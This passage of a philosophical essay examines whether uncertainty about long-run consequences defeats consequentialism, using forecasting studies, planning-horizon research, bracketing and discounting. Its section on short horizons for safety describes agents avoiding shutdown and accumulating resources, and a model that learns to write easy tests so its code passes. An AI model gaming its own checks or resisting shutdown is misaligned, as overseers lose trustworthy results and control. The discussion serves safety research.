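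A perfect set of predictions scores 1, and always guessing the average of the training families scores 0. The best predictions scored about 0.2 for school grades and material hardship, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. A score of 0.2 means the typical error was only about 11 per cent smaller than it would be from guessing the average. A simple model with four variables did nearly as well as the best teams. The variables were the mother's race or ethnicity, her education and her marital status at the child's birth, and an earlier measure of the outcome or something close to it.

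The teams' predictions were much closer to each other than to the actual outcomes, and combining them barely helped. The error depended far more on the family than on the method a team used. This suggests that better algorithms alone would not have helped much, though Salganik and colleagues point out that prediction might work better with other data, outcomes or groups of people.

The result is discouraging for anyone hoping to trace the consequences of saving the doctor's patient, whose daughter has not yet been conceived. But we can often predict averages without being able to predict individuals, so the experiment mainly supports Lenman's claim that we can't foresee the actual results of our acts. Greaves's problem would remain even if we could predict every average except those that depend on whether the donor gives.

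### Experts over twenty-five years

Evidence about forecasts over decades is rare because somebody has to record the forecasts and then wait. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024), in *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*, scored predictions that experts and other well-informed people had made in 1988 and 1997 about the next 5, 10 and 25 years. Some predictions were about which countries would declare themselves nuclear powers. Others, made only in 1997, were about secessions and changes in national borders.

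The study used the Brier score, $(f - x)^2$, where $f$ is the forecast probability and $x$ is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always says 50 per cent scores 0.25.

| Questions | Average score of experts | Average score of non-experts |
|---|---|---|
| New nuclear powers | 0.034 | 0.057 |
| Borders and secession | 0.097 | 0.092 |

Experts on nuclear weapons made clearly better forecasts than non-experts, and also beat a formula that was given the actual frequency of such events in advance. Experts on borders did no better than non-experts, and forecasts about borders lost accuracy over time about two and a half times as fast as forecasts about nuclear weapons.

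Some events are partly predictable 25 years ahead. But Tetlock and colleagues chose subjects that change slowly, to give forecasters a reasonable chance, and the samples were small, with 13 participants in 1988 and 34 in 1997. Only India, Pakistan and North Korea changed their status on the nuclear list over the whole period. In 1997 the participants also estimated the risk of nuclear war over the next century, and nobody will be able to score those answers fully until 2097.

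### The newest AI forecasters

AI systems have recently caught up with very good human forecasters over shorter periods. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports a series of comparisons in which professional forecasters were still clearly ahead of the bots in the second quarter of 2025. On 5 September 2026 an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup, a forecasting tournament, for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth. According to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, questions included the price of Brent crude oil and whether a hantavirus outbreak would spread beyond a particular ship. The winning system's developer had put less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars into it. The tournament's forecasts reach about four months ahead, and its human entrants are not necessarily the world's best.

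ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026) reports that several systems are now statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The institute cautions that it last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and has to extrapolate from them. On some questions, forecasters also see the current price in a prediction market, where people bet on the outcome. Dominus (2026), in *The copier line*, found that by August no entrant, human or machine, had clearly beaten that price. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, also treats the tournament successes as more like exhibition matches than strict tests, but accepts that the machines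 are now close to human performance.

None of this tests forecasts over decades. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* noted in March 2026 that ForecastBench had mostly been able to score only the questions with the shortest horizons. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has a commercial interest here, but any new test of long forecasts will have the same difficulty. A forecaster at the AI company Mantic told the Hindustan Times that he thinks humans are still better at forecasting years ahead, though competent AI forecasters haven't existed for long enough to check.

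| Evidence | How far ahead it looks |
|---|---|
| Weather forecasts, before they become no better than chance | About 15 days |
| Metaculus Cup | 4 months |
| Fragile Families Challenge | 6 years from the last interviews the teams could use |
| Tetlock and colleagues | 5 to 25 years |

To choose between two acts, a planner also has to know what would happen after each, but most forecasting tournaments test only predictions of what will happen. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* illustrates the difference with an election. If the Democrats win, the economy may well be bad the following year, but perhaps only because a bad economy caused the win. A voter wants to know what difference a Democratic victory would make. About a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute had tested AI systems on "if this happens, how likely is that?" questions, and the systems did much worse than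 on ordinary ones.

One remedy is to forecast many combinations of circumstances separately and compare those that differ only in who wins. Ten yes-or-no circumstances give $2^{10}$, or 1,024, combinations, which is tedious for a person but easy for a machine. A hundred give more than $10^{30}$, which is too many for any machine to work through one at a time. Pilditch (2024), in *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap*, argues that the rapid growth in possibilities, together with uncertainties that nobody can resolve, limits how well any AI system can reason about large, long-range decisions. He distinguishes reasoning as well as possible from reasoning better than people do. In 2024 he saw no evidence that AI systems did even the second, but the tournaments now provide some for questions a few months ahead.

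### How much better would forecasts have to be?

Suppose a better forecaster narrows the range for $p$ in the charity case from between 0.4 and 0.6 to between 0.48 and 0.52. The expected value of giving then runs from −30 to +50, so the comparison is still indeterminate despite the big improvement in knowledge. Giving breaks even at $p = 0.495$. For a range centred on 0.5 to lie wholly above that point, it has to be more than twenty times narrower than the original range, or more than two hundred times narrower if ten times as much is at stake in the long run.

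Better forecasting could also move the centre of the range, which would be far more useful. If good evidence showed that $p$ was between 0.55 and 0.65, the donor should give even though the range was still fairly wide. So a machine could help her by providing some reliable evidence about whether the effects are more likely to be good or bad, even if it couldn't predict everything that will happen in the next thousand years.

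It is an open question whether such evidence exists, and a better forecaster might find out. It might also find new arguments on both sides and become less sure what to do, even though it knows more. A case of simple cluelessness would then become a complex one, as happened with the example of helping the old lady when it was examined more closely.

### What METR's time horizon measures

METR, an organization that tests AI systems, estimates a system's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled human would need for tasks that the system completes half of the time. Reports about AI often mention this figure, and it is easy to mistake for a measure of how far ahead a system can foresee. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (METR, May 2026) gives a time horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model. METR considers measurements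 above 16 hours unreliable with its current set of tasks.

This figure measures how much work a system can get through before it fails, not its planning horizon $H$ or how long the effects of its work last. A programmer might need ten minutes to change the rule by which a city decides who receives housing benefit, and the change could affect families for generations. Another might need two weeks to write a puzzle-solving program that nobody will ever run again. An AI system that could do only the first job would have a much shorter time horizon than one that could do both, but the long-run consequences come from the first job.

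Errors do compound in such work. If the chance of a fatal mistake were the same in every hour, a system that succeeds at half of 16-hour tasks would succeed at a quarter of 32-hour tasks and about one in a thousand 160-hour tasks. Real agents can do better if they run tests, find their mistakes and fix them, much as the robot looks around after each corridor. This works because software tests produce results within minutes.

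### Games and the open world

A chess program has all the information it needs to plan. The rules specify which position follows each move, the game ends, and the final position determines whether the result is worth 1, ½ or 0. The program may still miss the best move because there are too many continuations to examine, but it soon gets the result and can play millions more games. Researchers can also isolate the effect of a single decision in more complicated games. The Forecasting Research Institute is testing AI forecasts with Freeciv, a strategy game about building civilizations, because a researcher can reload a saved game, change one thing and see what difference it makes, which is impossible with real history.

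A chess move also has consequences away from the board. The loser may sulk, miss his train home and meet his future wife on the next one. As far as the good of the world is concerned, the program is just as clueless about its move as the man helping the old lady across the road. But the designers only asked it to win, and it can often tell which move makes winning more likely. Whether a planner faces the objection therefore depends partly on what it maximizes:

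| What the planner maximizes | Doubt about a common measure? | Doubt about long-run probabilities? |
|---|---|---|
| The result of a chess game | No | No |
| The health, comfort and privacy of patients tonight | Yes | Very little |
| The number of oak trees alive in the year 3000 | No | Yes |
| Overall good, for ever | Yes | Yes |

The oak tree example shows that a simple goal isn't enough to remove the indeterminacy. Everybody can agree how to count oaks, so Finnis has little to object to. But a planner would have to know whether planting a forest now does more for the oaks of the year 3000 than paying for research into tree diseases or preventing a war. Nobody can confidently weigh the arguments about how each option would affect the next thousand years, and the planner will get no feedback until it is far too late.

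### Trained systems and hypothetical maximizers

Developers train AI systems largely on tasks like the chess game, which have an ending and a checkable result. A system that has learned to do well on them isn't necessarily a maximizing agent. Janner and colleagues contrast planners that use a predictive model with "model-free" systems, which learn directly which action to take in each situation. Even their own system uses its predictions only during training, and afterwards reacts to the situation it is in. Success at long tasks therefore doesn't show that a system has an estimate of the far future, or that its behaviour depends on one.

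Such a system can still face the problem when asked for advice. If a charity asks a language model which programme will do the most good in the long run, the difficulty lies in the question itself, and a confident answer doesn't remove it. Pilditch thinks organizations increasingly want this kind of help with policy and strategy. He warns that the harder a problem is to understand, the harder it is to notice a wrong answer, so people may come to trust the system without good reason.

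An AI system that aims to maximize overall good over the entire future is still hypothetical. It would face the same problem as a human consequentialist, though it would calculate faster and probably have better evidence. Suppose two teams each built one, using the same data and reward function but slightly different starting assumptions. In the charity case, the two systems could make opposite choices without a mistake in either calculation, as two donors with slightly different credences would.

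## Does stopping the calculation at a fixed horizon answer the objection?

If the far future makes the sum of consequences unmanageable, an agent could count them only up to some date. Suppose a village is deciding whether to drain a marsh. If it does, the first harvest from the new fields will be worth 10 units. In year 11 a flood that the marsh would have absorbed will do 15 units of damage, and in year 20 a road across the dry land will bring in 8. Leaving the marsh alone is worth 0.

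| Planning horizon | Value of draining the marsh | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 10 | Drain it |
| 15 years | 10 − 15 = −5 | Leave it |
| 25 years | 10 − 15 + 8 = 3 | Drain it |

The villagers know everything that will happen for 25 years and agree on what it is worth, but they can't decide until somebody picks a horizon. They can't pick one by lengthening it until the answer stops changing, because the answer is the same for every horizon from one year to ten and then reverses. If another loss of 4 comes in year 30, the answer will reverse again.

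The horizon can't be chosen by calculation, because working out which horizon leads to the best results requires first deciding how many years of results to count. The philosopher David Thorstad discusses a similar regress in work on bounded rationality, which concerns agents with limited time and brainpower. Such an agent has to decide how long to think, and that decision also takes thought.

Any reason for stopping at a particular year must therefore come from outside the calculation. That reason might show that later effects don't matter to the choice, or it might only explain why somebody left them out.

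### When nothing later could change the decision

Engineers who schedule batteries have worked out when they can safely stop looking further ahead. A battery's owner makes money by charging it when electricity is cheap and selling when it is expensive. *How long is long enough?* (2024) defines a "forecast horizon" as a period long enough that the best decision now would still be best whatever happened to prices afterwards. Suppose electricity costs 10 cents today and 50 cents tomorrow, and the law caps all later prices at 45 cents. The owner should sell everything tomorrow, so she needs only today's and tomorrow's prices to decide whether to charge the battery today.

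*Mapping High-Performance Regions in Battery Scheduling* (2026) uses a related idea, the "effective planning horizon", beyond which more information about the future adds no profit. An engineer with a complete record of prices can find this horizon by trying longer horizons until the profit stops rising, but this requires prices from beyond the effective horizon.

If the villagers knew that everything after year 25 would add up to a loss of less than 3 units, they could safely stop calculating there, because the later effects could not change the choice. The doctor who operates on a man of thirty knows of no such limit, since his descendants may affect the world for as long as there are people. To stop safely, she would need something like the assumption that Moore and Smart made but could not prove.

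### Shorter plans from an inaccurate model

Even if later effects matter, an agent may get better results by not planning for them. In *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* (2015), Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues distinguish how far ahead an agent plans (its planning horizon) from how much of the future counts when somebody judges its results (its evaluation horizon). They found that an agent that has learned its model from limited data can do better with a planning horizon shorter than the evaluation horizon, even when it has enough computing power to plan further ahead.

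The main experiment used 1,000 small random worlds, each with ten situations and two possible actions. The planner learned its model from between 5 and 50 short records of random behaviour. Its results were judged with a discount factor of 0.99, which corresponds to a horizon of about 100 steps, but it could plan with lower factors, which gave it a shorter horizon. As the planning horizon grew, the planner's real results typically improved up to a point and then got worse. The best horizon was longer when the planner had more data.

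Jiang and colleagues explain this as overfitting, in which a method has so much freedom that it fits accidents in its data. A planner that knows the rewards and looks only one step ahead takes the largest immediate reward in each situation, so errors in its model of what happens next can't mislead it. With a longer horizon, the best policy (a rule that gives an action for every situation) depends on the model. With ten situations and two actions, there are 1,024 possible policies. Jiang and colleagues proved that at least 256 of them can each be best under some model if the horizon is long enough. A far-sighted planner must choose among these using a few observations, and may choose one that looks good by luck.

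A simpler example shows when a short horizon helps. Option A yields 1 unit more than option B now. Estimates of how much better B will be later have normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 3. A far-sighted planner uses such an estimate, while a short-sighted one ignores it and always picks A.

| B's true later advantage | Average loss if short-sighted | Average loss if far-sighted |
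|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.37 |
| 5 | 4 | 0.36 |

When the later effects are equal, estimation errors lead the far-sighted planner to pick the wrong option 37 per cent of the time. When B's later effects are much better, the far-sighted planner picks the wrong option only 9 per cent of the time, but the short-sighted planner always does. A short horizon therefore helps only if the later differences are usually small compared with the errors in estimating them.

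Later work has mostly refined this result. Jiang, Singh and Tewari studied how much an agent with an accurate model loses by looking less far ahead, in *On Structural Properties of MDPs that Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning* (2016). The loss depends on how the world responds to actions and where the rewards lie. The method in *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error* (2019) sets a separate horizon for each situation, based on how inaccurate the model is there. Lefebvre and Durand found that a shorter horizon may be especially useful to an agent that sees only part of its situation, in *On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability* (2025).

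Short horizons are still common in 2026. *HaM-World* (2026) describes a planner that normally looks 6 steps ahead in simulated control tasks and replans after every step. On four tasks, the best horizon was between 6 and 14 steps. Extending the horizon from 6 to 20 steps worsened results on three of the tasks by 9 to 86 per cent and more than tripled planning time.

But these researchers knew that a short planning horizon worked better only because they could measure the results over a longer period. The later rewards still counted in full, and the planner predicted them poorly. Those poor predictions are a good reason to distrust long forecasts, but they don't support a shorter evaluation horizon. Nobody can make the same comparison over the thousand years after the doctor's operation.

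### Setting aside the people one is clueless about

In *Bracketing Cluelessness*, Kollin, Clifton and colleagues (2025) propose that an agent "bracket", or set aside, the effects on those beneficiaries for whom she is clueless about which option is better. This principle applies however soon or late the effects occur. An agent may be able to predict that buried drums will leak in three hundred years, yet have no idea how a speech will affect next year's election. In practice, though, bracketing would usually exclude effects in the far future, because people are usually more clueless about them.

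Their main example is Mogensen's choice between paying for bed nets and granting a sick child's wish. Future people lose 100 units if natural resources run out and gain 50 if they don't. The probability that resources run out is 0.3 if the donor grants the wish, and could be anything from 0.2 to 0.8 if she buys nets. Kollin and colleagues use 0.3 as the lower limit for nets, but then nets would never be better than the wish for future people, and the donor wouldn't be clueless about them. With 0.2, the example works as they intend:

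| Beneficiary | Value of the nets | Value of the wish |
|---|---|---|
| Child at risk of malaria | 10 | 0 |
| Child who could have a wish | 0 | 1 |
| Future people | −70 to +20 | 5 |
| Total | −60 to +30 | 6 |

The comparison of totals is indeterminate. Under bottom-up bracketing, the donor instead compares the options for each beneficiary separately, sets aside the beneficiaries for whom the comparison is indeterminate, and adds up the effects on the rest. She sets aside future people, which leaves 10 against 1, so she buys the nets.

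This rule can choose an option that is certain to do less good. Suppose the evidence allows any probability that a river will flood:

| | If the river floods | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Plan A | Ann gets 1 and Ben gets 10 | Ann gets 1 and Cara gets 10 |
| Plan B | Cara gets 20 | Ben gets 20 |

The agent can't tell which plan is better for Ben or which is better for Cara, so she sets both aside and chooses Plan A for the sake of Ann's 1 unit. But Plan B produces 20 units whatever the river does, and Plan A produces only 11.

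Kollin and colleagues therefore prefer top-down bracketing. The agent looks for the largest groups of beneficiaries for which the comparison has a definite answer, and follows those answers if they don't conflict. In the river case, the largest such group is all three people, so she chooses Plan B. In the charity case, it is the two children, so she still buys the nets.

Under either rule, an agent's choices can go round in a circle:

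| | Dee | Eli if it rains | Eli if it stays dry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option X | 2 | 2 | 10 |
| Option Y | 1 | 20 | 2 |
| Option Z | 0 | 10 | 20 |

If the evidence allows any probability of rain, X beats Y and Y beats Z, because the agent sets Eli aside and considers only Dee. But Z beats X, because its total is higher in any weather. Suppose she has X and can swap it for a slightly worse version of X. If she refuses, she will be offered Y for X, and if she refuses that too, Z for X. She would accept Z if she still had X, so she would take Y earlier to avoid ending up with Z. Since even the worse version of X beats Y, she accepts the first swap and gives something up for nothing.

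Kollin and colleagues reply that she should first rule out any plan that is definitely worse in total than another plan she could carry out, and then use bracketing only to choose among the rest. This prevents the pointless loss. They are not confident that this rule is the best way to extend their theory to a series of choices, since it may fail to recommend gathering information when an agent clearly should.

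A more serious difficulty is how to divide the beneficiaries. Different acts lead to different people being born, so there may be no future person whose position the agent can compare across both options. Kollin and colleagues suggest treating regions of space and time as the beneficiaries instead. Suppose one region contains the malaria child's village for the next thousand years, including all the future people in the example, and another contains the child who wants a wish. In the first region the nets are worth between −60 and +30, so the donor can't tell whether they do more good than harm there and sets the whole region aside. That leaves only the second child, for whom the wish is worth 5, so the donor should grant the wish.

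Choosing where a region ends therefore raises the same problem as choosing a horizon for the village. Kollin and colleagues ask for divisions fine enough to allow the bracketing somebody might want. This requirement would rule out such a large region, but it assumes we already know which effects we want to set aside.

If the principle is correct, it justifies ignoring some effects rather than merely omitting them. The philosopher Brian Hedden objects to similar principles on the ground that the reasons concerning one person can favour neither option without balancing exactly, so a small reason concerning somebody else need not decide between them. Kollin and colleagues answer that this begs the question, since on their view a person about whom the agent is clueless provides no reason either way. Their positive argument is that bracketing agrees with common sense in these cases. This gives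 the principle some support, but only if we trust the intuition that the nets are clearly better, which Greaves and Mogensen put in doubt.

### Simple rules for deciding

In *Heuristics for clueless agents*, Thorstad and Mogensen (2020) recommend asking how to decide rather than what to do. They imagine an investor, Frank, who buys the shares his evidence supports, but does so because mysterious voices told him to. He makes the right choice in an irrational way. If making the right choice is different from deciding rationally, we might know how an agent should decide without knowing which option is best.

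They think the right procedure is fairly clear in three cases. Somebody with a billion dollars to donate should gather a lot of evidence and build detailed models of the long-term effects of some of her options. Somebody with five hundred dollars should hand the decision to an organization with more resources, or do a quicker version of the same research. Somebody wondering whether to get out of bed should decide quickly, considering only a few short-term effects.

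One reason for the difference is that thinking has costs, and more thinking isn't worthwhile when little is at stake. The other is that more information can make a prediction worse. Anyone predicting how many miles a car will last should consider its make and model, but adding the driver's weight tends to make the predictions less accurate. Statisticians explain this by dividing the expected error into three parts:

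$$\text{expected error} = \text{irreducible error} + \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}$$

Irreducible error comes from noise that no model can remove. Bias is a tendency to predict too high or too low, and variance is how much the predictions change when the training data change. A more complicated model usually has less bias but more variance, as in the overfitting that Jiang and colleagues studied. Models of the distant future need many variables and assumptions, and researchers can't check them because nobody has observed the long-term effects of even an ordinary act such as getting up early.

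The lack of observations also makes it hard to show that simple rules do better. By comparing predictions with scores, researchers have found that people can predict tennis results quite well by picking the player they have heard of. *Why expect “heuristics” to be robust to unknown unknowns?*, a post on an effective altruism forum, questions why such success on local problems should carry over to the very long run.

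Thorstad and Mogensen allow that long-term effects may account for most of an option's expected value. They claim only that how people should make decisions is much clearer than how they should act. That is a good answer to the worry that a consequentialist would never finish deliberating. But someone who gets out of bed without considering effects centuries away has decided sensibly and still has no reason to believe that getting up was better overall than staying in bed.

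### A wall that lasts until 2100

The donor who gives her five hundred dollars to an organization has limited her own task, while other agents receive limited tasks from somebody else. Thorstad's *Institutional Decision-Making Heuristics* gives the example of the Thames Estuary 2100 Project, which had to work out how high to build London's estuary wall so that it would last until 2100. If the wall is too low, the city may flood, and if it is too high, taxpayers pay more than they need to. The engineers don't need to decide how far ahead to look, because their instructions include a date.

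Such an agent can reasonably ignore some effects that would matter to a maximizer of overall good. The engineers have promised to build a wall, and they would do their job badly if they stopped to consider who will be born because of the work. The hospital robot is in a similar position when it carries blood samples.

But a limited role excuses ignoring something only if somebody else is dealing with it. Suppose two designs for a wall cost the same and would both last until 2100. After that, people could add height to the first but would have to demolish and replace the second. The engineers' instructions give them no reason to prefer either design. An engineer who noticed the difference should still tell the people who commissioned the wall, who could not use a limited role as an excuse for ignoring it.

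Those people also had to choose 2100 over 2080 or 2150. They might have done so because engineers can't predict sea levels further ahead, or because a wall wears out anyway. But if they were trying to maximize good consequences over all time, they were in the same position as the villagers with the marsh.

### Short horizons for safety

An AI developer might have a different reason to want a short horizon, since a far-sighted system may be harder to control. In *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021), Alexander Turner and colleagues study why planning ahead can lead an agent to keep its options open.

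Suppose an agent can shut itself down permanently or enter the first of three connected rooms. Once inside, it can stay put or move between rooms. Each room gives a random reward per step, and so does being shut down. An agent that counts only its first step compares the first room with shutdown, so it prefers shutdown half the time. An agent that counts a very large number of steps compares shutdown with the best of the three rooms, so it prefers shutdown only a quarter of the time. With 99 rooms, it would prefer shutdown only one time in a hundred.

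Turner and colleagues prove a general theorem about this. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, explains that the theorem holds for every discount factor, but shows only that *at least* as many ways of assigning the rewards favour the choice with more options as favour the alternative. For the one-step agent the two numbers are equal, which is consistent with the theorem. Turner and colleagues also conjecture, as an extrapolation they don't prove, that when the discount factor is close to 1, the best policies tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents.

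Thorstad argues that these results don't show that AI systems are likely to disempower humanity. An agent that avoids shutdown doesn't necessarily want to take control of anything. He also imagines replacing shutdown with "Dreamland", a huge network of connected states in which an agent can do only harmless things such as counting sheep. The same counting argument implies that most agents would choose to enter Dreamland and stay there. If a clever agent would instead see that Dreamland is much like being shut down, then we can infer little about what the agent will do from the number of states a choice leads to.

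Thorstad also objects that we cannot learn which rewards an agent is likely to have by counting the possible ones. He values helping an old lady across the road at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers gives another possible set of values, but he could not easily have ended up with it. Adding blackmail and murder as options creates many more possible sets of values that favour crime, without making him more likely to commit a crime. This is a strong objection to predicting an agent's behaviour from the count alone. It does not show that training reliably produces safe values, so a developer might still prefer a short horizon as a precaution.

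Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues propose a precaution of this kind in *MONA* (2025), short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". In one of their examples, a language model writes tests for a program and then writes the program. If developers train it to maximize its total reward over both steps, it can learn to write very easy tests so that its program will pass. MONA instead trains the model on each step using only the immediate reward and the approval of an overseer, who considers whether the step looks useful for the rest of the task. Passing the tests later adds nothing to the reward for writing them, so the model has no incentive to use one step to set up a trick in another. It could still learn to exploit mistakes in the overseer's judgment.

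Whether a short horizon makes AI systems safer doesn't affect whether later effects matter. Developers have less need for short horizons if Thorstad is right and more if Turner and colleagues are right about resources, but the village still loses 15 units in the year 11 flood either way.

### What replaces the later years

An overseer's approval brings the later future back into the decision, and so does a common method in planning. A chess program that looks ten moves ahead doesn't treat the position it reaches as worthless. It estimates how good that position is and adds the estimate to its calculation:

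$$\sum_{t=0}^{H} r_t + \hat{V}(s_{H+1})$$

$s_{H+1}$ is the situation just after the planning horizon, and $\hat{V}$ is an estimate of the value of everything that follows from it. For the village at the end of year 10, the correct estimate is $-15 + 8 = -7$. Adding this to the 10 units from the first 10 years gives 3, the same total as a 25-year horizon gives.

The villagers could plan only ten years ahead and still make the right choice if they had a good estimate of the value of the later years. Leaving that estimate out gives the same answer as setting it to zero. A chess program can learn to make good estimates from the results of millions of games. Nobody has such results for the far future, so the estimate is as uncertain as the long forecast it replaces.

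An overseer has the same difficulty. One who looks 15 years ahead would refuse to let a MONA-trained planner drain the marsh, and one who looks 25 years ahead would approve. An experienced engineer can usually judge a program and its tests well enough. But an overseer who had to judge which of two charities is better for the next thousand years would face Greaves's problem, even if the system she oversaw planned only its next step.

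### Who chose the year?

Finnis claims that people finish such calculations by concentrating on the consequences of something they already wanted. In the marsh example, a farmer who wants the new fields can defend a horizon of 10 or 25 years, and a fisherman who loves the marsh can defend one of 15. They agree on every forecast and value, and both add correctly. If each chose his horizon to suit his wishes, a prior aim decided the result, as Finnis claims.

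His charge is weaker when something other than the preferred answer determines the horizon. The battery owner can prove that later prices won't affect her decision. In Jiang and colleagues' experiments, the amount of data determined how far ahead the planner should look, though someone still had to choose the longer period over which to judge the planner. In London, the date is openly based on a prior aim, and Finnis would not object, because he accepts calculation that serves a definite objective. The engineers can say that their wall is the cheapest way to keep the city dry until 2100, but not that it is best in the long run.

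Before anyone suggests draining the marsh, the village could agree to judge every project over 15 years. Neither the farmer nor the fisherman could then choose a convenient year. But the village would leave the marsh alone, and by year 25 it would be 3 units worse off than if it had drained it.

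## Does discounting later consequences answer the objection?

With a fixed horizon, the villagers count year 10 in full and year 11 not at all. A discount factor avoids this sudden drop because each year counts for slightly less than the one before. But somebody still has to choose the factor, and that choice can determine whether the villagers should drain the marsh. If the last effect of draining it is a loss of 4 units in year 30 and all years count equally, the total is −1, so they should not drain it. If each year counts for 2 per cent less than the one before, the total is about +0.9, so they should.

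People discount later benefits for two different reasons. Some think a benefit counts for less because it comes later, a view economists call pure time preference. Others discount a later benefit because it is less likely to arrive. A woman who plants a walnut tree for her grandchildren might think their walnuts matter less than her own, or she might think a storm could fell the tree first. She could use a discount factor of 0.98 a year for either reason, but she could use weather records to correct it only if her reason was the storm.

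Economists also discount future money because later people will probably be richer, so an extra pound will benefit them less. That reason does not apply here because the units measure value rather than money.

### Is later value worth less?

In *A Mathematical Theory of Saving* (1928), the philosopher and economist Frank Ramsey asked how much of its income a nation should save. He refused to discount later enjoyments relative to earlier ones, calling the practice "ethically indefensible" and blaming it on weakness of imagination.

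John Rawls took the same view of a single life in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). Finnis, who disagrees with Rawls about much else, approvingly quotes his remark in section V.2 of his own book that "mere temporal position" is no reason to prefer an earlier moment of life to a later one. Someone who avoids an hour of toothache today by accepting two hours next month, though certain that next month will come, makes the mistake Rawls has in mind. Finnis adds that life is full of unforeseeable contingencies, so people can plan it as a whole only through general commitments. He therefore rejects a bias towards the present without asking anyone to calculate a lifetime's consequences.

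The toothache involves only one person. To reach the same conclusion about generations, we also need to assume that people must not favour their contemporaries over those born later. Rawls assumed this, and thought that living people who discount the welfare of later generations take unfair advantage of coming first. Finnis also requires impartiality between persons, but he lets each person direct her efforts first to her own well-being, because she takes part in the basic goods through her own choices.

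The economist Kenneth Arrow defended some pure time preference because he thought that giving all generations equal weight would require too much of the living. Suppose that by giving up 1 unit now, people could provide 0.001 units a year for ever. Without a discount, the total gain is infinite, so they should make this sacrifice and each further one like it until they have hardly anything left. The next generation would then have to do the same. With a discount of 1 per cent a year, the gain is worth only 0.1 units, so they may keep the 1 unit. In his view, a generation may give itself extra weight, much as parents may favour their own children.

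The demand is a difficulty for a maximizer, but a constant discount rate is a strange way to express partiality. At 3 per cent a year, a stranger born in 2126 counts about 21 times as much as one born in 2226, although nobody alive today has a closer tie to either. At 1 per cent, one death now outweighs 23,000 deaths a thousand years from now. A generation that favoured itself would only need to give the living extra weight, and could weight all later years equally. Rawls regarded time preference as an ad hoc way to soften the demands of utilitarianism, and thought the need for it showed that something was wrong with the theory.

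Some economists argue instead that a government should adopt whatever discount rate its citizens show in their own choices. That may be a good rule for spending citizens' money on the citizens themselves, but it is much less persuasive when the effects fall on people not yet born, whose choices nobody can observe.

### How far a discounted sum reaches

If an act makes every future step better by one unit, its discounted value is

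$$1 + \gamma + \gamma^2 + \gamma^3 + \cdots = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}$$

At $\gamma = 0.99$ the discount weights sum to 100, the effective horizon, so an endless stream of equal benefits is worth the same as 100 undiscounted steps of them. Steps beyond the horizon still count, since the first 100 carry only about 63 per cent of the total weight, and it takes 459 to reach 99 per cent.

A discount doesn't guarantee a finite total if the effects grow. Suppose they grow by a fraction $g$ at each step. The sum is then

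$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t (1+g)^t = \frac{1}{1-\gamma(1+g)}$$

provided that $\gamma(1+g)$ is below 1. Otherwise the sum has no limit.

| Growth per step | Total at $\gamma = 0.99$ |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100 |
| 0.5% | 198 |
| 1% | 10,000 |
| 2% | Infinite |

If a patient's descendants doubled in number every thirty years, they would grow by about 2.3 per cent a year, which is faster than a 1 per cent annual discount would reduce the weight given to each of them. No population can grow at that rate for ever, but the discounted total depends heavily on when the growth stops.

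### The charity case a hundred years on

In the charity case, the expected value of giving ran from −190 to +210. Suppose the long-run effect, good or bad, arrives in exactly 100 years, and the donor multiplies value by $\gamma$ for each year of delay. The expected value of giving is then

$$10 + \gamma^{100}(2000p - 1000)$$

As before, the evidence allows any $p$ from 0.4 to 0.6.

| Discount per year | Expected value of giving | Verdict |
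|---|---|---|
| 0 | −190 to +210 | Indeterminate |
| 1% | −63 to +83 | Indeterminate |
| 2% | −16.5 to +36.5 | Indeterminate |
| 3% | +0.5 to +19.5 | Give |
| 5% | +8.8 to +11.2 | Give |

The verdict changes at a discount rate of about 2.95 per cent. At 3 per cent, the discounted effect a century away is smaller than the near-term gain of 10, whether that effect is good or bad. The donor has learned nothing about population or farmland between the third and fourth rows of the table, so $p$ is as uncertain as before.

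No single rate would settle all such cases. If the effect arrives in 200 years, giving is better at any rate above about 1.5 per cent. If the effect is ten times as large and arrives in 100 years, the rate must be above about 5.2 per cent. A donor who merely favoured the living, say by giving future people a tenth of the usual weight, might not get an answer, because the range would still run from −10 to +30.

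The verdict also depends on when the donor chooses. A second donor, ninety years from now, could have the same near-term gain on offer, the same evidence about $p$ and the same discount of 3 per cent. The long-run effect would then be only ten years away, and her range would run from −137 to +157. She would be no more ignorant than the first donor, but the indeterminacy would return because the closer effect is discounted less.

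### When later events cancel an effect

Suppose that each year there is a 1 per cent chance that somebody finds the firm's buried waste drums and makes them safe. The probability that they are still there when they are due to leak, in 300 years, is $0.99^{300}$, or about 5 per cent. An agent who multiplies the harm by 0.05 is calculating expected value in the ordinary way, without claiming that people in 300 years matter less. She would have to change the 0.05 if she learned that nobody was looking for the drums.

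Tarsney (2020), in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, applies this idea to the whole future of civilization. The paper tests longtermism, the view that what people ought to do depends mainly on how their acts might affect the far future. The version published in 2023 compares two ways of spending $1 million. Health programmes would provide about 10,000 years of healthy life, while research on pandemics would slightly raise the probability that humanity survives the next thousand years.

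Tarsney estimates the increase in that probability, $p$, with deliberate pessimism. If all of humanity worked on nothing else for a thousand years, it could surely raise its chance of survival by at least one percentage point. A million dollars buys about 20,000 hours of work out of the $10^{16}$ that people will do in that time, so

$$p = 0.01 \times \frac{20{,}000}{10^{16}} = 2 \times 10^{-14}$$

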